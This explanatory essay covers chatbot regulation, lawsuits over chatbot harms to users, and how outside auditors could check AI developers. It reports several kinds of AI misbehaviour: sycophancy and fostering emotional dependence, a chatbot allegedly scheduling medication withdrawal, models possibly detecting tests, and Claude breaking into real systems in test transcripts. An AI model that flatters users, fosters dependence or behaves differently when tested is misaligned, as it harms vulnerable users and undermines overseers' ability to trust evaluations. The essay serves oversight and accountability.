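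New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and cuts the reporting time to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is similar and takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any American state.

These laws hardly cover everyday well-being. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The dependence of 1.5 million people on the warmer assistant would not count as such an incident, and neither would sixty suicides that followed sixty separate conversations.

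SB 53's whistleblower rules would therefore do little to protect an engineer who revealed the dependence survey, although other employment laws might protect her. An Illinois auditor could find the company compliant without reading the survey. The statutes would be fairly easy to extend, since they already require developers to state a policy and follow it. A legislature could require a second framework on emotional dependence, but none of the three states has done so in these laws.

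### How a false claim becomes deception

Older consumer protection laws already cover some of this conduct. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar law. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. If a company advertises that its assistant does not encourage dependence, and its own survey suggests otherwise, the regulator can use the survey as evidence that the advertisement was false, without having to prove that dependence is bad for people.

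Under laws against deception, a court can use a developer's published account of goods against it. A company that promises not to optimise for time spent, and then rewards its staff for raising it, faces legal trouble as well as embarrassment. But the law also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a court can test a promise to alert parents within an hour, while a promise of "stronger protections" may be too vague to prove false. Regulators can still argue that omissions and misleading overall impressions count as deception, though these are harder to prove.

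In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how their chatbots affect children (Fortune, 2025). It also asked how the companies make money from engagement, which is close to what an outsider would most like to know. The FTC can make such demands without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and the companies' answers don't automatically become public.

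States have brought most of the later cases. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about sycophancy and delusional outputs. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first case by a state over harm from a chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expected other plaintiffs to use the Florida suit as a template and lawmakers to learn from it which features they might prohibit.

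Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to increase engagement and build dependency. They argue that its former nonprofit status helped make the company look safer than it was. If a court agreed, a governance structure that failed to protect users could count as part of the deception.

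OpenAI replied that it already had protections for children and would keep improving them. It also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or similar purposes (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI can use these figures to answer a charge that ChatGPT is bad for typical teenagers, but they provide little information about the heaviest users, who showed the strongest signs of dependence in the research OpenAI helped to run.

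Oregon followed with a lawsuit on 17 November, seeking at least $2.035 billion. The state accuses OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe for children while knowing it lacked adequate guardrails, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). The complaint alleges that ChatGPT for Teens failed to alert parents when young users raised suicide or eating disorders. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no specific incident in the state had prompted the suit.

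These allegations are unproven, and the plaintiffs may not win the sums they demand. But states have shown they can make such cases expensive. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, in a settlement that ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state.

### The wrongful-death suits

Families have also sued under tort law, which makes companies pay for injuries caused by negligence or defective products. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company's chatbots play characters that users choose or invent, and it argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case proceed.

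According to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others before any jury decided hers, then filed for bankruptcy in October. The company listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million. Bankruptcy usually halts private lawsuits and makes people with unpaid claims share the remaining assets, so a right to sue a small developer may be worth much less than the harm suffered.

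Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to their lawyers at Edelson (2026). On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases be coordinated, including the Raines' suit and one over a murder-suicide, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets one court handle shared questions and the exchange of evidence, but it is not a ruling on what caused the deaths.

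The proceeding was still growing in October 2026. By then the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) had filed more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another family sued after their daughter, who had epilepsy, died, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the plaintiffs win, or if OpenAI settles many cases for large sums, companies will have a financial reason to test long conversations more carefully. That reason will be strongest for the most serious harms, since few people sue over milder ones such as feeling slightly lonelier.

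### Did the law change what companies did?

Several product changes came soon after suits, inquiries or new laws.

| Date | Legal pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI adds pop-ups that direct users to help |
| 4 August 2025 | | OpenAI announces break reminders |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | |
| 11 September 2025 | FTC questions seven companies | |
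| 29 September 2025 | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | Newsom signs SB 243 | |
| 28 October 2025 | Two senators announce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | |
| 29 October 2025 | | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s |

Almost any change that autumn would have followed some legal event, so the table is weak evidence that the law was effective. It lists four events from 26 August to 28 October, and there was also a Senate hearing on chatbots on 16 September. Of the 61 days in September and October, 48 fell on the day of one of these events or in the two weeks after it. A company that picked its launch date at random from those two months would have had a 79% chance of seeming to respond to pressure.

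The order of events can rule out some explanations. OpenAI announced break reminders ten weeks before SB 243 became law, so the statute cannot have required them, although the bill was already before the legislature. OpenAI's parental controls came five weeks after the Raines sued, which is quick for a new product feature. The company may have started work earlier and hurried the release because of the suit, or the controls may have been nearly ready anyway. Internal schedules would show which, and they could emerge in the coordinated cases.

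The evidence about Character.AI is better because the company gave its reasons. Fortune reports that the company cited questions from regulators when it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chats by 25 November 2025. Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures* reports that the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, denied that the timing was linked to the lawsuits and pointed to research on chatbots' effects. Both statements can be true, since the regulators' questions were separate from the lawsuits. Anand also expected some users to leave, so the decision put growth at risk.

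This is the clearest case of legal pressure acting alongside other causes. No statute required the change. SB 243, signed 16 days earlier, required a crisis protocol, notices and some limits on sexual content, but still allowed minors to chat. Open-ended inquiries and unpredictable damages may have worried the company more than a list of duties it could easily meet.

The change was also incomplete. The Kentucky Attorney General noted in the state's complaint that minors could still use other features, including one for interactive stories. Garcia called the company's plan to check ages "meaningless without transparency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*. And because the limits were voluntary, a buyer could drop them. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*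 (2026) describes how forty attorneys general raised that concern in the bankruptcy court.

*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed legal costs in its filings but said the business would have been unsustainable without them. The bankruptcy therefore doesn't prove that lawsuits can shut down a harmful business.

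Other evidence would be more convincing than dates. A feature that a company offers only where the law requires it almost certainly exists because of the law. A feature that copies an arbitrary detail of the law, such as a reminder exactly every three hours, probably does too. If a developer gave three-hourly notices to adults in New York but none to adults in Texas, that would be strong evidence that New York's statute works, and it would suggest that the developer had no such commitment of its own.

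### Lobbying and delay

Companies that resist an internal safeguard can also resist a law. While California's legislature debated SB 243, it also considered a stricter bill, AB 1064. The first version would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). State senators narrowed it to companion chatbots that could foreseeably do serious harm, such as encouraging a child to self-harm (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto AB 1064*, 2025). Governor Newsom vetoed even that version. In *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, Lima-Strong (2025) concluded that he had largely sided with technology groups that lobbied hard on both bills.

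Newsom's stated reason is worth considering, though. In a message quoted by Newsday, he warned that the bill might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of such products. A language model can produce almost anything if a user tries hard enough, so a developer could rarely prove that its chatbot was incapable of a forbidden answer. A lawyer might well have advised it to bar minors altogether. The bill's supporters could have answered this objection by requiring a low measured failure rate instead.

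The industry has also tried to remove the states' power to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for federal legislation to override them, except for those on child safety. Such legislation could still override rules on adults' well-being, even though most of the people who might depend on the warmer assistant are adults.

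Developers disagree about regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a campaign group that opposes state-by-state regulation, while Anthropic gave $20 million to one that favours stronger rules. Lobbying has delayed protection more than it has prevented it. After the veto, Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* promised a stronger bill for 2026, and within a year Newsom had signed the limits on chatbot sessions.

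The law can still lag behind changes in the product. The coordinated suits arose from GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, but OpenAI withdrew that model from ChatGPT about two weeks after the judge's order. The first reports under SB 243 are due nearly two years after Newsom signed it. Rules about particular features become outdated fastest because a developer can, for example, replace a closing question with some other invitation to keep talking. General rules against deception and negligence stay useful longer. Oregon sued over ChatGPT for Teens 91 days after its launch, without waiting for a new statute.

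### Whose account of goods does the law impose?

An effective law may still replace a company's view of what is good for people with a government's. For example, China's draft rules on human-like AI protected users from dependence, but also required providers to train on data that reflected "core socialist values". Rules that protect users from flattering chatbots may also deprive them of honest answers to political questions.

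Democracies can misuse such powers too. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, used consumer-protection law to demand records from four AI companies because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answers deceptive, but a state could use the same reasoning to punish opinions its officials disliked. The housebound widower who enjoys talking to the warmer assistant might also resent a legislator who decided that those conversations were unhealthy.

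Most of the American and European rules partly avoid this problem because they restrict how a company may treat people more than they prescribe how people should live. The AI Act forbids impairing users' ability to decide, and deception law forbids misleading them, but both leave the decision to the user. Limits on children's sessions are more paternalistic, though legislators have long restricted what companies may sell to children. A limit on adults' conversations would be harder to defend and, in the United States, might well be unconstitutional.

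The less a law assumes about what is good for people, the less it can do about a product that harms them with their consent. A legislature could still require the company to tell adult users about the dependence survey and to offer them the assistant's earlier manner as a setting. The widower could then keep his companion, and other users would learn of a risk that only the company had known about.

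## What outsiders would have to see

In the invented case of the warmer assistant, the dependence survey and most of the evidence about whether a safeguard worked stay inside the company. An outside reviewer should start with the governing documents, which identify who could have stopped a harmful update. Records of particular decisions then show whether any of those people tried. Evidence about training shows what the company rewarded, and tests of the live model can catch problems that the documents don't reveal.

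| Evidence | Who holds it | Outsiders who have seen some of it | What can stay confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing documents | The company, its trustees or foundation, and their lawyers | Attorneys general and large investors; the public, since Anthropic's listing | Supplier prices, names of people who declined a seat |
| Decision records | Product and safety teams, rarely the board | Journalists, through employees; courts and regulators can demand them | Unreleased features, revenue forecasts, junior employees' names |
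| Training evidence | Research teams | Evaluators who study catastrophic risks | Code, exact settings, users' conversations |
| The model's behaviour | Anyone with an account, though only the company sees real conversations at scale | Nonprofit testers and academics | The test prompts, until testing ends |

### Governing documents

An outsider needs to see the trust agreement or its equivalent, every agreement that affects how a trustee, director or founder may vote, and all earlier versions of these documents, with their dates. Anthropic's trust agreement became public with its listing, while OpenAI still keeps the contract between its foundation and its public benefit corporation private. Without the earlier versions, a reader can mistake the current terms for the original ones. For example, someone who read only Anthropic's final prospectus would not learn that the consent rule for the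 seventh director was probably new. The developer should also list when each trustee's or director's seat was empty and explain any long gap.

Executives' pay targets belong with these documents because a bonus can work against a charter. If a head of product earns an extra $2 million for raising daily users by 5% and nothing for keeping dependence down, she knows which result her employer wants more. Securities rules require Anthropic, as a listed company, to describe how it pays its chief executive, finance chief and three other highest-paid executives, though it can omit a target if publishing it would cause competitive harm. The rules don't cover the product managers who choose between versions of a model, and OpenAI, as a private company, doesn't have to file this description.

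A company could hand over everything on this list and still hide the problem. It could put a voting promise in a side letter, or move a growth target from the chief executive's contract to the bonuses of people three levels down. The request should describe agreements by their effect rather than their title, and cover the pay of everyone who can approve a launch. The company's top lawyer should also sign a statement that the disclosure is complete.

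### Decision records

The useful records for an update are the metrics the company chose before the test, the results for every version it tried, the reviewers' written advice, the name of whoever made the decision, and their reasons for overruling anyone. Most companies routinely produce something like this. Employees who talked to reporters are the main reason the public knows how OpenAI came to launch a GPT-4o update that flattered users.

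The law gives outsiders access to only part of this material. Delaware lets a stockholder with a proper purpose inspect board minutes, but those seldom cover routine updates, and lawsuits mainly bring out information about particular injuries.

The outsider should choose which decisions to examine, and should not choose at random. If a company shipped 200 updates in a year and overruled its well-being reviewers on five, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of the five only 41% of the time. It would be better to ask for the 20 updates that raised usage most, since the company would most want to keep those.

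Companies can keep damaging evidence out of the records outsiders see. Managers can ask for advice by phone, consult the reviewers after the real decision, or copy a lawyer into the discussion and claim legal privilege. Interviews help, particularly with people who objected and were overruled. The number of experiments on the company's servers is also hard to disguise, so an outsider can compare it with the number of decision records and ask about any difference.

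### Training evidence

OpenAI has explained that a thumbs-up signal helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but not how much weight the signal had. The weight alone would not show the signal's influence, which also depends on how much scores differ between answers. Suppose a company truthfully reports that its specification counts for 90% of the reward and user feedback for 10%. If the candidate answers to a typical prompt differ by 0.05 on the specification score and by 0.5 on the feedback score, the specification changes the total by 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and feedback changes it by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. User feedback then has slightly more influence than the specification on which answer gets the higher reward.

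Outsiders would do better to ask for the result of an experiment. The reviewer writes several thousand pairs of answers, each with one frank and one flattering answer, and the company scores them with the full reward it used in training. The reviewer then publishes how often the flattering answer won. The company can keep its code and settings secret, since competitors would learn very little from the percentage about how to build a rival model.

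The company could pass this test and still train on user preferences indirectly. It might keep only the conversations after which people came back and train the next model on them. It might also train twenty versions with a reward that excludes user preferences, then launch the one with the best retention, so that selection favors retention as a reward signal would. OpenAI chose the flattering GPT-4o update partly in this way. The reviewer therefore needs to know how the company scored answers, filtered its data and selected its final version.

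Some outsiders are now getting roughly this kind of access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four assessors, who can receive model checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), source code, and training and evaluation data. One of them, Apollo Research, will put a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will first assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. The team could use many of the same records to check whether training rewarded emotional reliance, but nobody has asked them to.

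### The deployed model

Anyone with an account can test how a model behaves, but small changes take a surprising number of prompts to detect. Suppose 10% of replies are sycophantic before an update and 13% afterwards. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, known as 80% power, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of prompts needed for each version is

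n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) / (0.13 − 0.10)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures the random variation in the two samples and comes to 0.2031. So n is about 7.85 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or 1,770 prompts per version. Detecting a rise half as large, to 11.5%, would take about 6,700 prompts per version. Common Sense Media used 201 prompts to compare crisis referrals. With that many per version, a tester would detect the rise to 13% only about 16% of the time.

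The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but they often aren't. A tester might write 177 scenarios and word each one ten ways. If the model flatters someone about a bad novel, it will probably do so again when the wording changes, so the tenth version adds little information. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With ten prompts per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 1,770 prompts give only as much information as about 480 independent ones, so the tester needs about 6,550. Sending the same prompts to both versions of the model reduces that number somewhat, because a scenario that leads one version to flatter will tend to have the same effect on the other.

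Grading errors also raise the number of prompts needed. If the grader catches 90% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the measured rates are 13.5% and 16.05%. The gap shrinks to 2.55 points, and the tester needs about 3,040 independent prompts per version.

Unannounced updates can ruin the comparison. Suppose the company begins switching accounts to the new version while the tester is still collecting the "before" sample, so that 40% of those replies come from the new version. The apparent gap falls to 1.8 points, and the chance of detecting it with 1,770 prompts drops from 80% to about 38%. Once the company has withdrawn the old version, the tester can't collect a clean sample. Regular testing solves this, but someone who runs a fresh test every week at the 5% level can expect two or three false alarms a year.

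Researchers often use the developer's programming interface (API), which is cheaper and easier to automate than the app. But the app may add a system prompt, memories of earlier conversations, and software that sends some messages to a different model. Plans can differ too. A tester with only a Plus account would have missed the October 2026 update that made GPT-6 less flattering on the free and cheapest plans. The warmer assistant would be even harder to test, because its warmth depends on months of remembered conversation that a new account doesn't have.

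A company could also cheat on the tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted, and a company could similarly make its chatbot behave better for accounts that look like testers'. Models may do something similar without any instruction from the company. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was about the possibility that models recognise tests, which would weaken the results. The best remedy is to measure real conversations. An outsider could supply grading instructions and have the company apply them to a million recent chats without anyone reading the chats, much as OpenAI did in its study with MIT. Sampling error would then hardly matter, though the outsider would have to trust or verify the company's choice of chats.

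### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best recent example of privileged access concerns catastrophic risk. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims the company did not intend. It gave METR the internal version and published a redacted one.

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. It attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public led them to think Anthropic's monitoring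 was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

That last finding is the strongest argument for privileged access, because a careful reader of the public report would have thought the monitoring was better than it was. But the reviewers saw only the internal report and called their own work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could also have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and its feedback did not change the conclusions.

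METR had much deeper access that autumn for another project, which studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

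Here, too, the public and private texts differed. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Someone who read only the public statement could not know how close the figure was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

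Preparing evidence for an outsider can also expose things the company had missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems, and found three. While assembling transcripts that METR had requested, the company's staff noticed a set that the search had overlooked, which contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

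### A review of well-being

METR's work shows that a company can give outsiders access, but a team reviewing users' well-being would need different people and records. It would need psychologists and statisticians, since its main task would be to follow users over months. It would also need records of the company's product experiments, which a review of a model's capabilities can largely ignore. Finally, it would need the developer to set thresholds. METR could argue about whether Anthropic had crossed its warning threshold for automated research because the company had set one, but no developer has published a level of emotional dependence at which it would withdraw an update.

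Surveys would need particular care. In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a survey of model use. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR still accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence. A well-being reviewer should have the anonymous individual answers, since a summary table would hide such a mistake.

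The timing of outside reviews would also have to change. Evaluators have usually examined new models around launch, but METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for risks from misalignment. The case for periodic assessments is at least as strong for well-being. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic came after the model's launch, so reviews limited to new launches would have missed it.

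Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle here than in METR's field, because a dependence rate would not help a rival build a more capable model. The one real difficulty is that competitors would copy a finding such as "this tone of voice raises retention by two percent." The reviewers could report the harm without disclosing the technique that caused it.

### Levels of assurance

Readers need some way to tell whether an auditor spent a week with one document or three months inside the company. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, which they considered the highest level reached in practice as of January, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At the second, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the organisation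 as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and say the leading developers should move to the second soon. They think nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

On this scale, METR's October review would presumably rank low because it relied on one company document, while METR's eleven-week project would come closer to the second level. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a case of relying on a company's word. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. That confidence is reasonable if the answers were true, but METR had limited means to check them.

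Unlike the audits Illinois will require, the proposal covers addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to lapse when its assumptions stop being true. For well-being, that could mean withdrawing a favourable finding whenever the company changes its reward signals or the assistant's default manner. Some caution is warranted because the paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do this kind of work and could expect more of it if the proposal succeeded.

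Embedded evaluators are the most ambitious version now in use. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Sam Altman had promised the same level of access at OpenAI in September. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's four agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise, and he reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

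Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo would often need OpenAI's confirmation to publish an employee's account of a meeting at which someone overruled the well-being team, because that account may be the only evidence.

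Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish enough evidence for outsiders to form their own views, partly because outsiders could then tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. METR's November assessment fell well short of that standard because of Anthropic's redactions. A well-being review could come much closer, since tables of survey results by age and amount of use would contain most of what another researcher needs.

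### Who selects, pays and dismisses the auditor

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had divided loyalties when it audited the energy company Enron. Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress required a committee of independent directors to hire, pay and oversee a listed company's auditor, barred auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

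Drug trials show what happens when the sponsor controls publication. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with the published articles. The agency judged 38 trials positive, and all but one of these were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published and 11 were published in a way that suggested a positive result. A doctor who read every published article would have thought that nearly all the trials had succeeded.

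The clearest evidence about selection and payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment they ran with the regulator on a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had a second team recheck some of their readings. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't separate the effect of payment from the others.

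METR is in a better position than Arthur Andersen was, because it takes no cash from the companies it evaluates. But Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR accepts free use of Anthropic's models, which is worth a lot of money. By its own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding, through the research organisation RAND, to a foundation whose main donors invested in Anthropic. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic can withdraw their access to its models.

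Since Gyges wrote this in September, METR has publicly doubted Anthropic's monitoring and disclosed how much the company had redacted, which doesn't look like doing a friend a favour. But the point about dismissal stands however well METR's present staff behave, because Anthropic chose METR and can stop inviting it. The terms have also sometimes been looser than the word "independent" suggests. For the launch of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit, though METR approved the final text.

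Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from a developer, and work on standard terms, so that a company can't shop for a lenient reviewer. A developer could go further without new law. OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trustees could choose the well-being reviewers, pay them from a fund the company can't take back, and have the sole right to dismiss them. The reviewers would be only as independent as the foundation or the trust, but the product team would no longer choose them.

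### A record made before the decision

Even an excellent auditor will struggle to identify the cause of a good decision after it has been made. In October 2026, Dario Amodei defended Anthropic by listing choices he described as good for safety and very costly commercially, including its support for California's SB 53, strict biological safeguards and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to act as it did. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each choice.

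The list is decent evidence about Anthropic's character, but it doesn't show which safeguard, if any, was responsible. The trust, the founders' convictions, the staff's loyalty, or fear of bad publicity could explain every item on it. More good decisions wouldn't help if the same four explanations fit all of them. Outsiders would learn more from a case in which the explanations predict different outcomes, such as a profitable update that the founders wanted and no journalist knew about, but that a committee stopped.

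A record written before the decision can reveal such a case. It would state what the company will do if nobody objects, how much revenue or growth it expects, which results would stop the launch, and who can overrule whom. Each reviewer would add a recommendation before seeing the others'. Suppose the company recorded that it would launch the warmer assistant on Tuesday and expected it to bring in $160 million a year. If the company cancelled on Monday, and the well-being team's veto was the only thing that had changed, the veto would be the likely cause. Minutes written after the cancellation would be much weaker evidence, because by then everyone would know which reasons sounded best.

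Some evidence from medicine suggests that early records change what people report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials that a US government institute had funded to test treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcome in advance, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published afterwards, only two did. Treatments and trial methods also changed over those decades, so registration may not explain the whole drop, but it meant researchers could no longer choose the outcome after seeing the data.

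A developer could do the same without revealing its plans. On the day it completes a record, it would publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the text. Altering even one word of the text would completely change the code. When the developer later releases the record, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text is unchanged. The company could still write dozens of records and release only the flattering ones, so it should number them and publish a code for every update that reaches a test on users. Outsiders could then count the records it withheld.
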